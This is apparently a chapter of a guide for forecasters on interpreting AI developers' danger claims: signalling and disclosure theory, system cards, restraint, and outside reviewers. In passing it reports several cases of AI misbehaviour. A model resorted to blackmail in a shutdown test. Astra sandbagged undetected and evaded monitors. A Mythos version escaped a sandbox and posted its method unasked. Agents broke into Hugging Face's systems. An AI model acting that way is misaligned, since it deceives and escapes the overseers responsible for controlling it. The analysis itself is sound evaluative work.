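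Anthropic may still have gained from reporting the blackmail, because a model that plots sounds clever and a company that publishes embarrassing results earns a reputation for honesty. A product lead at Anthropic also told Goldman that the company shares its safety standards to put pressure on other developers. These gains seem to me smaller and slower than a contract with a bank, so the report of blackmail is easier to believe than a boast about hacking would be. Believing the report means accepting that the model resorted to blackmail in the test. The testers had designed the scenario to force a choice between shutdown and manipulation, so the result is much weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

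Goldman also worried that other companies would respond to the backlash by disclosing less. If they did, a count of published incidents would make the most open developer look like the most dangerous one.

Outsiders who endorse a warning may have their own incentives to do so. Peter Swire, who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that security vendors and companies' chief security officers have a "rational incentive" to point out how bad a new development could be, so their agreement with Anthropic in April was not fully independent of its claims. The developer and blogger Simon Willison had less to sell. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he supported the restriction on the day it was announced, though he was reacting largely to Anthropic's own evidence.

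The AI Security Institute's tests were better evidence than any of these opinions. Scientific American reports that Mythos succeeded at the institute's expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time, and that no model could complete them before April 2025. But Mythos faced almost no defences in the tests, which Martin compared to a striker scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

### What cheap talk can still convey

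A forecaster can sometimes learn from a biased speaker whose claims nobody can check, as Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, a speaker knows something that a listener must act on. The speaker can say anything without penalty, but wants the listener to end up with a belief somewhat different from the truth. The closer their interests are, the more the listener can learn from what the speaker says.

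In a simple case, the danger of a model is a number *m* between 0 and 1, and the forecaster initially considers every value equally likely. Only the developer knows *m*. It sends a message, and the forecaster then forms a belief *y* about *m*. The forecaster wants to be accurate, so its loss is (*y* − *m*)². The developer wants the forecaster's belief to be 0.1 too high, so its loss is (*y* − *m* − 0.1)². Both sides know the rest of this setup.

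A forecaster can't rely on exact numbers from a developer who wants its model to seem slightly more dangerous than it is. If the forecaster believed the numbers, the developer would report a danger of 0.5 as 0.6. A forecaster who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the developer would report 0.7 instead, and the exaggeration would keep growing until the forecaster could learn nothing from the numbers.

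A vaguer language does survive. Suppose the developer has only two messages, "low" for any danger below a cut-off *c* and "high" for any danger above it. A forecaster who hears "low" should believe the midpoint of that range, *c*/2. After "high", the best belief is (1 + *c*)/2. For the developer to stick to this language, it must be indifferent between the messages when the danger is exactly *c*. It would then like the forecaster to believe *c* + 0.1, which must therefore lie halfway between the two beliefs:

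*c* + 0.1 = (1 + 2*c*)/4, which gives *c* = 0.3.

"Low" means a danger from 0 to 0.3, and the forecaster believes 0.15. "High" means 0.3 to 1, and the forecaster believes 0.65. A developer whose model has a danger of 0.2 would like the forecaster to believe 0.3, but saying "high" would raise the belief to 0.65. With only two words to choose from, the developer can't exaggerate slightly, so it does better by admitting that the danger is low.

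The developer can't credibly add a third message. The same indifference condition makes each range longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Even if the lowest range had no length, the next two would take up 0.4 and 0.8, a total of 1.2 on a scale that is only 1 long. With two messages, the cut-off between them is 0.5 − 2*b*, where *b* is the bias, so it reaches zero at a bias of 0.25. At or above that bias, the developer would say "high" whatever it knew, and the forecaster would learn nothing.

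With a bias of 0.1, the two words still cut the forecaster's average squared error from about 0.083 to 0.031. This is the best case, because there is always another stable outcome in which the developer's words carry no information and the forecaster ignores them.

The message that goes against the developer's interest is more useful because it is more precise. "Low" narrows the danger to a range of 0.3, while "high" narrows it only to a range of 0.7, since a developer that wants to look dangerous says "high" in more circumstances. If the developer instead wanted the forecaster's belief to be 0.1 too low, the cut-off would move to 0.7, and "high" would become the more precise message.

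A forecaster has to work out the direction of the bias separately for each danger. A company that sells hacking skill to defenders benefits when people believe its model is dangerous at hacking, so its claim to that effect is weak evidence. A warning that a model is dangerously deceptive is much stronger evidence if it comes from a company that would prefer customers not to think about deception. When a developer is courting investors and placating a regulator in the same week, the direction of the bias may be unclear, and then neither message counts as an admission against its own interest.

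There is an important exception when the speaker chooses what to learn. Crawford and Sobel's model assumes she already knows the truth, whereas a developer decides what to test and how carefully. *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei, 2015) studies a speaker who must spend resources to learn. If she can choose how fine-grained her information is, and is biased towards larger actions, she can convey more precise information when she recommends a larger action. Similarly, a company that hopes to find impressive cyber skill may pay for detailed tests of it, and may then be able to report more precisely on a dangerous model than on a weak one. So a forecaster shouldn't dismiss a detailed alarming claim just because it suits the company, since the same interest may have led the company to test more carefully.

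Most real statements also carry some penalty if they are false, since a developer can be fined or lose its reputation. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers such statements, which fall between claims that a speaker can lie about without penalty and claims that a listener can verify. Speakers in Kartik's model mostly exaggerate. Listeners allow for this and can still tell many speakers apart, but speakers near the top of the scale can't exaggerate enough to stand out, so they all make the same claim. A forecaster should therefore expect the strongest claims to be the least informative.

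### When silence is bad news

A developer can also say nothing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that a listener can sometimes learn a great deal from silence. In their models, as Kartik explains, speakers can withhold information but can't lie. That roughly fits a developer whose test results an outside auditor could check.

Let danger run from 0 to 1 again, with every value equally likely, and suppose all developers want to look safe. If readers assume that a silent developer's model has an average danger of 0.5, every developer with a result below 0.5 will publish it. The remaining silent developers then have results between 0.5 and 1, and readers who notice this raise their estimate to 0.75. Developers with results between 0.5 and 0.75 then publish too. This continues until only the developer of the most dangerous model is silent, so readers can infer that a silent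 developer's model has a danger of 1.

Economists call this unravelling, and it needs strong assumptions. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) drops one of them, that disclosure does the discloser no harm. Suppose publishing a result hurts a developer as much as looking 0.1 more dangerous would. Then developers above 0.8 stay silent, and readers should infer a danger of 0.9 from silence. If the harm is 0.25, half of all developers stay silent and readers should infer 0.75. If it is 0.5, nobody publishes, and readers learn nothing from silence.

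AI developers have real reasons to withhold information about their models' dangers. Details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, and a full account of a biology test might serve as a recipe. Rivals can learn from test methods. The blackmail episode suggests that embarrassment is another reason. A forecaster should therefore be more suspicious when a developer withholds a summary score, which would help no attacker, than when it withholds the method behind the score.

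In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye also dropped the assumption that the speaker is known to have something to disclose. A speaker with nothing to disclose has no way to prove it. If only half of all developers have run a test, those with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for those with no results. In the uniform example, readers should then infer an average danger of about 0.59 from silence, hardly more than the 0.5 they started with. Even if 90% have run the test, the figure is only 0.76.

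Dye's argument has the unpleasant consequence that a developer may look better for not having tested. It is worth finding out whether the developer ran the test before reading anything into its silence. Silence is much more informative when a law or published policy obliges the developer to test.

In spring 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Goldman reports that OpenAI said the model was not a "frontier" one and did not need a card. OpenAI could have given the same reason for a harmless model, so the missing card was weak evidence of danger. That same spring, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and waited weeks to publish its model card, which an AI governance expert called "meager". A forecaster can't tell from the timing alone whether Google was hiding results, still collecting them, or just slow to write the card.

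Readers tend to make the opposite mistake and trust silence too much. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in the laboratory. In each round, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the receiver guessed high.

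Senders revealed the good numbers and withheld the bad ones, and many receivers guessed too high when they saw nothing. If everyone reasoned perfectly, a sender with any number above 1 would reveal it, and a receiver who saw nothing would guess 1. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected, and the senders' beliefs about the guesses were accurate on average. The senders were therefore hiding bad numbers because they could tell that doing so would benefit them.

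If senders always hid 1s and 2s and revealed the rest, the right guess after silence would be 1.5. A receiver who guessed 3, the middle of the whole scale, would be guessing double the right number, which would benefit a sender with a 1.

Receivers were too trusting when they got no repeated feedback. Forecasters rarely get it either, and may not learn what a silent developer knew until years later, if ever.

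### Actions that cost something

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an action can convey what words can't. Employers in his model can't see how able an applicant is, but able people find studying easier. If the higher wage for graduates makes a degree worthwhile for able people but not for less able people, only the able will get one. Employers can then infer ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful.

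Even if a speaker loses a great deal by taking an action, it is evidence of honesty only if a liar would lose more by taking it than an honest speaker would.

In an invented example, a developer says its model is too dangerous to launch. Launching would earn $500 million but, if the model really is dangerous, would also bring $300 million in expected lawsuits and repairs. Holding the model back therefore costs an honest developer $200 million and an exaggerating one $500 million. If a reputation for having such a powerful model is worth $300 million, the honest developer holds back and the exaggerator launches, so the forecaster can tell them apart by whether they launch.

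If the developer is short of computing power and could earn only $100 million from a launch, an exaggerator would give that up for a reputation worth $300 million. The honest developer and the exaggerator would then both hold back, so the forecaster would learn nothing from their restraint. The same is true when a launch would bring in full earnings but the reputation is worth $600 million, which is one reason to be more sceptical of dramatic restraint shortly before a share sale.

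Delaying a release is usually the weakest signal a developer can send. Models run late for many reasons, and outsiders seldom know the original release date. A delay is a stronger signal if the company had already promised the model to customers, or if a rival took its customers in the meantime.

Restricted access is better evidence when the people left out would have paid and the developer could have served them. It is poor evidence when the developer lacked the capacity to serve them or when exclusivity itself attracted customers. Forgone revenue is the strongest candidate of the three if the developer has given it up for good, but many developers that appear to give up revenue are only postponing it.

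Anthropic's motive for restricting Mythos in April 2026 is ambiguous, because the leaked draft also described the model as expensive to run. On 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted launch, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) gives its price as double that of the Opus models, and Help Net Security puts it at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic therefore postponed the revenue from a wider release until it could offer the public a model of this class far more cheaply. It might have been waiting for better safeguards or for lower running costs.

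Anthropic's conduct after June is more informative. It built Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same underlying model, but lifted some safeguards only in Mythos 5, which it offered only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It diverted some high-risk requests in Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", and that this would catch some legitimate scientific and security work.

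High running costs are a poor explanation for diverting these requests to a smaller model. Diversion saves computing power, but a company that wanted to save it would divert the long or easy requests, not the dangerous ones. Anthropic had less reason to annoy paying scientists if it thought its own warnings were empty. The annoyance was modest, though, since those customers still got an answer, and Penn expected fewer such diversions over time.

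### The charge that danger talk is marketing

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls its regulator. Sacks instead accused Anthropic of frightening legislators into passing rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

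Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing". He said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a rebuttal a week later, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), Albergotti called the idea that safety talk is just a commercial tactic a "convenient line" for accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. Sacks was a venture capitalist as well as an official, so the forecaster should also ask what he gained from being believed.

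The details of the law weaken part of his charge. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic and excludes nearly every start-up. The law could still help Anthropic against large rivals that test less. Critics also say the company tries to write rules in its own favour. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) describes a dispute over draft legislation that Anthropic had secretly circulated to US lawmakers. When a campaigner asked why anyone should trust the company, Amodei admitted to mistakes but defended its strategy as a "race to the top", in which responsible work by one leading developer raises the standard for all.

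In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Nobel laureates; Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement; and Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI.

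A document that took a position on how dangerous AI is would be unlikely to attract both Verdon and Soares. The signers agreed on something narrower, that Anthropic doesn't deserve its reputation for safety. The centre takes the danger very seriously. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the centre's complaint that Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. The centre also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, whereas Sacks had blamed the company for too much regulation. Both accusations could be true if Anthropic wants rules that suit it, but the two critics' accounts support each other less than their shared hostility suggests.

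Some of the signers also have relevant interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open AI models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded the rival developer xAI. The timing was convenient for anyone who wanted to influence the share sale.

The centre's most useful charge for a forecaster is that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A developer that has promised to stop at a certain level of danger gives up a lot by announcing that it has reached that level. Without the promise, it gives up much less by making the same announcement, so a forecaster should give the announcement less weight than before. Amodei's "race to the top" is a reason for staying at the frontier and isn't a response to this point.

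Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings about AI can be alarming and an advertisement at once, "intentional or not". Serazio was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic the month before. Coxon had written that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio's reasoning is that companies valued so highly need to be selling something extraordinary, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation.

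Serazio explains well why talk of danger might be profitable, but he doesn't measure whether it is. In his own study of more than seventy AI commercials, he found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, so companies apparently don't think the threat of extinction sells chatbots to television viewers. If talk of danger works as advertising, its audience is more likely to be investors, large companies and governments.

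A developer's motive to exaggerate its model's dangers is a reason to give its warning little weight. People who expose a sales pitch often wrongly treat that motive as evidence that the model is safe.

Even a sincere warning can be weak evidence about a particular model. People who expected little from AI did not start frontier AI companies, so the founders probably believed it would be powerful and dangerous long before they trained any particular model. They could sincerely give the same warning about the next model, whatever the tests find. Cases where a developer has lowered its claims as well as raised them are more useful. Anthropic, for example, reported that Mythos had contributed less to research than its own staff first claimed, which a company that wanted only to look powerful could have left out.

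## Reading a system card

A system card contains both the developer's conclusions about a model's dangers and its test results, so it is the best place to check whether the results support the conclusions. But cards are long. The one for Claude Mythos Preview has more than 240 pages, most of which are irrelevant to any particular forecast.

### An order of reading

Forecasters should start with the developer's conclusion about each capability threshold. They should copy the conclusion and the threshold's definition word for word, because small differences in wording matter a great deal. They can then ask, for each test, what score would have changed the conclusion.

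A forecaster can then find the tests behind the conclusion and check who chose the pass mark. One biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) asks the model to predict how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble. OpenAI set the pass mark at 0.600 on expert advice, and Astra scored 0.528. A mark of 0.5 would have reversed the result. OpenAI admits that the marks for its three newest biology tests were difficult to set.

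The scoring rule also affects what a test result means. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) counts a Cyber Range scenario as passed if the model broke into the simulated network at least once in 16 tries. A model that succeeds on only 20% of tries would pass 97% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶). That rule is sensible for finding out what a model can ever do, but it is a poor guide to real attacks in which one failed attempt alerts the defenders.

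The next thing to check is elicitation, meaning how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, because a weak attempt produces a reassuring score. Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos Preview at the default effort setting, with extended thinking switched off. Outside testers found that the model was still improving when it reached their limit on how much text it could produce, so their results are minimum estimates of its ability. A model might also do badly on purpose. OpenAI reports that Astra could do this undetected when testers told it to, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability than it used to be.

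The comparison group can mislead as well. Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 was probably not less helpful than Opus 4.5. Everyone had 16 hours, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread them over four days and the others over three, and each group had only ten or twelve people. For a forecast of harm, the most useful comparison is with people who had only the internet. Anthropic tested six such people, and the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than they did.

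Forecasters can look for results that a developer left out by checking which tests in the previous model's card are missing from the new one. Developers often have a fair reason for dropping a test. Anthropic dropped biology tests on which Opus 4.5 had already reached the ceiling. OpenAI retired two of the three tests on which it had based its cyber rating of GPT-5.3-Codex, so readers of the Astra card can't compare the two models on those tests. A test dropped without explanation deserves more suspicion.

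Forecasters should also check whether the developer tested the version it released. For some biology tests, Anthropic used an earlier version of Mythos Preview from which it had removed the trained refusals. This is a good way to measure capability, but it doesn't show what a customer could get from the product. The cyber results in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, are for the version available to approved defenders, while ordinary customers get a more restricted one. Developers can also revise a card after publishing it. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September 2026, once to correct health scores after finding a mistake in its test set-up.

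Finally, forecasters should find out who outside the company examined the work, and whether those reviewers ran tests or read the developer's argument. Reviewers who only run tests may miss a bad inference the developer drew from a correct score.

### "Does not reach", "cannot rule out" and "treat as reached"

A model meets OpenAI's threshold for High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "does not reach High capability" but that it expected models to do so "in the near future". *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* reached the same verdict on the next model. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold.

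"Does not reach" means that the developer has judged the ability to be absent, though the model may be close to having it. "Cannot rule out" means that the tests no longer show the ability to be absent. OpenAI had three cyber tests and considered passing all of them "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. Earlier models had failed at least one, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex not consistent enough for High, yet GPT-5.3-Codex raised the score on the consistency test only from 87% to 90%. Its score on Cyber Range rose more, from 53% to 80% of scenarios.

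OpenAI also published less alarming results from Irregular, a security company. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. On Irregular's three sets of shorter challenges, it did no better than the older GPT-5.2-thinking, scoring 86%, 72% and 53% against 100%, 80% and 53%. Irregular ran the two models with different software, so the comparison is imperfect, but the results are still a good reason not to read "cannot rule out" as "probably has".

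Within a day, some readers had treated the card's precaution as a finding anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman wrote on X that this was "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Fortune then explained that OpenAI believed the model was good enough to count as High.

The table uses invented figures to show how much each wording might change a forecast that starts at a 30% chance that the model has the ability.

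| Developer's wording | Chance of this wording if the model has the ability | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not reach the threshold | 10% | 70% | 0.14 | 6% |
| Cannot rule it out | 50% | 28% | 1.8 | 43% |
| Reaches the threshold | 40% | 2% | 20 | 90% |

When a developer writes "We treat it as reached," it is reporting a decision about safeguards. If the developer has already said that it can't rule out the ability, the decision adds almost no evidence about what the model can do. The decision does matter for a forecast of harm, because stronger safeguards make a successful attack less likely. For example, if the chance that the model has the skill rises from 30% to 43% while the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards falls from 20% to 14%, the product stays at about 6%.

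OpenAI used all of this language again for Astra, at a higher level. Under its framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them "without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

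By 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI had run more tests, delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and concluded that the model did meet the threshold. If a forecaster had asked in August whether OpenAI would say this by the end of the year, using the 7 August definition, the answer would have been a clear yes because the definition had not changed.

This episode shows that "cannot rule out" can precede a "yes", but one case doesn't establish how often that happens. In September, OpenAI was still describing its February release as the first model it had "treated as" High.

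Only part of the slowdown was about Astra, so it is a weaker costly signal of Astra's capability than it looks. OpenAI was also responding to an incident, not involving Astra, in which its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while taking a cyber test. The two-week training pause followed that incident. After the August finding, OpenAI added a requirement to monitor all use of Astra with tools. It estimated that its monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. This is a substantial cost, and easier to attribute to the finding than the pause is. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

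### From test to conclusion: Astra's cyber ability

When reading a system card, it helps to list the results that someone could check by repeating a test separately from the developer's stated beliefs. Astra's card contains many checkable results about the model's cyber ability.

Astra's most striking score is 100% on ExploitBench. In this test, a model gets 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, with the patch for each, and must turn them into working attacks. OpenAI warns that contamination (relevant material in the training data) may have inflated this result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. The scoring is also generous, because one full success in five attempts earns full marks for a flaw.

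OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra far outperformed the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws nobody had reported. This is much better evidence than the 100% result, because Astra could not have remembered the answers.

Other tests also show a large improvement:

| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
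|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out long attacks | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

None of these scores establishes that a model is Critical. For that, OpenAI relied heavily on two trials in which its experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts realised that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Astra took control of the operating system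 within 12 hours, starting from an account with few privileges.

OpenAI then wrote that "we believe that Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity threshold". That conclusion requires several judgements beyond the trial results. The definition requires success against "many" systems, and OpenAI's own experts describe two. Irregular's results support the claim by adding attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI evidently counts its browser and operating system targets as hardened, and whether Irregular would agree depends on how each defines the term.

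"Without human intervention" is also debatable, because the experts spotted the missing protections and told Astra to try again. This is a small objection, since they gave it no technical help. OpenAI's restatement of its conclusion at the front of the card matters more. There, OpenAI writes that Astra can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". That wording is easier to satisfy than the formal definition, which refers to critical systems and flaws of all severity levels.

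OpenAI's conclusion may still be right. The results are strong evidence that Astra could break into a current browser in under two days with no expert guidance, and a forecaster can use that directly. For a question about "many hardened critical systems", a forecaster must rely partly on OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI had a commercial reason to lean towards yes, since it was about to offer these abilities to defenders, but answering yes also obliged it to strengthen its safeguards.

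### The same model in the launch posts

OpenAI published two other texts about Astra at launch. *Safety overview* (2026) is nearly identical to the first pages of the card. It gives the Critical rating but leaves out Irregular's failures against the hardest targets and the warning about contamination. The main announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens by calling the model the smartest and most aligned in the world and listing the 100% on ExploitBench among its achievements. The card, by contrast, mostly compares Astra with OpenAI's earlier models.

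OpenAI reports in the overview that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it is less likely to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning and can sometimes get past internal monitors when told to attempt sabotage. A forecaster can give this unflattering finding more weight than the cyber scores OpenAI advertised.

The two texts also diverged after launch. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded the card's account of the limits of its alignment tests and added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. The card's opening summary mentions limits that arise because models can notice when they are being tested, but the corresponding paragraph in the overview does not. A card is therefore worth rereading a few weeks after launch, even if the announcement hasn't changed.

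### When the tests run out

The part of the Mythos Preview card on automated AI research relies far more on judgement. Anthropic had to decide whether the model could speed up AI development enough to fit two years of progress into one. It had once used a set of research tasks to rule this out, but Mythos Preview beat the top human scores on all of them. Anthropic could no longer rule out such a speed-up with these tasks, so it had to find other evidence.

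One source was a survey of 18 people, one of whom thought the model could already replace a junior researcher or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so this time. A forecaster should use the numbers without adjusting them.

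Anthropic also examined a trend line, combining hundreds of tests into a single score and comparing its models' recent rate of improvement with their earlier rate. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. Taken alone, that suggests the pace of progress may have doubled. Based on interviews with the researchers, Anthropic said that humans had produced the gains with little help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the research is secret. Some external reviewers received more detail.

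Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them, and the average answer was about four times. Because research also needs computing power, Anthropic estimated that overall progress had less than doubled, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

To interpret that estimate, suppose that progress rises as a fixed power of productivity. If a 40-fold gain in productivity would double progress, the power is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 30%. If the power were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would double progress and the model would cross the threshold. Anthropic doesn't state the power behind its conclusion, so readers can't tell how close the model is to the threshold.

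Anthropic's answer was "no" mainly because its Responsible Scaling Officer made a qualitative judgement that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic supported this with examples of failures, including one in which the model reran identical code about 160 times in search of a lucky measurement. It also wrote that it held the conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". A "does not reach" conclusion based on this kind of judgement should get a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than one based on the model failing a test.

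### What cards leave out

A survey of many cards can show which gaps are common, which a reader can't learn from a single card. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, compared the documentation of five frontier models, then examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face. More than 90% of those cards covered the model's architecture, but only about 65% had anything on safety evaluation, and often very little. They also found 947 different section titles, including 97 for information about how to use the model. This variety makes it hard to notice when something is missing.

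They then had three language models score the public documentation of 50 models for completeness, taking the majority verdict on each topic. Developers such as Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI reached about 80%, and most others fell below 60%. The largest gap was in coverage of deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points. They lost 124 points on hallucinations and 116 on child safety, each also out of 200.

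These scores measure whether a developer wrote about a topic in detail, and a detailed account can still be wrong. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly assessment led by Stanford researchers, xAI scored 14 out of 100, tied for the lowest mark, while IBM scored 95. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers changed some criteria. The index also covers topics other than danger, such as training data, computing power and how people use the models, so a forecaster can learn little from a developer's score about whether its card covers the danger in question.

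Developers have traditionally published system cards when they release a product, so the cards can miss models used only internally. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for six weeks before its card came out. The most serious incidents in the card involved earlier versions of the model, from that period and before. A tester told one of these versions to escape a sandbox and contact a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let employees use them. Outsiders would have learned none of this if Anthropic had published only the final version's results.

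Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that California's law and the European code require some reporting on internal use but don't specify what developers should make public. They propose a list of disclosures, including how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The paper doesn't measure how many developers already publish this information. A forecaster can use the list to find gaps in a system card. The likelihood of an accident inside a company depends heavily on how much unsupervised work its models do, and a card that covers only the public product gives little information about that.

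### Outside reviewers and redactions

Since developers keep some safety evidence private, the best check is often a review by an outsider who has seen it. Anthropic (2025) included such a review in its pilot sabotage risk report, which examined whether Claude Opus 4 might, on its own, take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. The company judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". An internal team whose job is to challenge the company's safety arguments reviewed the report, as did METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR broadly agreed with the conclusion but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

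Anthropic blacked out text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. METR, the internal team and Anthropic's technical staff could read the full text, and Anthropic asked both sets of reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. It also gave METR material that was not in the report, such as further evidence that Opus 4 fell short of the next capability threshold.

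A redaction that the developer marks and explains isn't a sign of danger in itself. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a blacked-out passage seriously undermines the report's conclusion. If an independent reviewer who had read the passage would object publicly 70% of the time if it did, and 5% of the time if it didn't, the reviewer's silence lowers the 10% to about 3%. Without such a reviewer, the figure would stay at 10%. The content of the redaction also matters, because a developer can easily justify withholding details of a security system, but withholding the final estimate of risk would be alarming.

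Review takes time, which limits its use for forecasts about new models. Anthropic finished its report on 26 October 2025, using evidence up to 20 August. By then it had two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and it said the conclusion did not cover them. Anthropic also admitted that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation on the sabotage tests, so those measurements remained weak despite METR's agreement.

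With longer access, reviewers can look for problems themselves. Charnock and colleagues describe how a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what they publish but can't veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

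The next month, OpenAI described a broader arrangement with tighter limits in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These rules affect what a forecaster can conclude when reviewers don't mention a danger. If METR staff at Anthropic looked for a danger and their published report doesn't mention it, the veto rule makes it unlikely that the company suppressed a major finding about it. At OpenAI, the danger may be outside the assessor's scope, or a report on it may be delayed. A forecaster with a question that closes on 31 December should therefore treat an assessor's silence in November as very weak evidence of safety. METR also works at both companies, so its verdicts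 on the two are less independent than verdicts from separate organisations would be.

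## Reading a spokesperson's hedges

A press statement is usually a few sentences long and includes no test results. A forecaster can still learn something from it by working out exactly what the speaker has claimed, which is often less than readers assume.

### Four questions to ask of any statement

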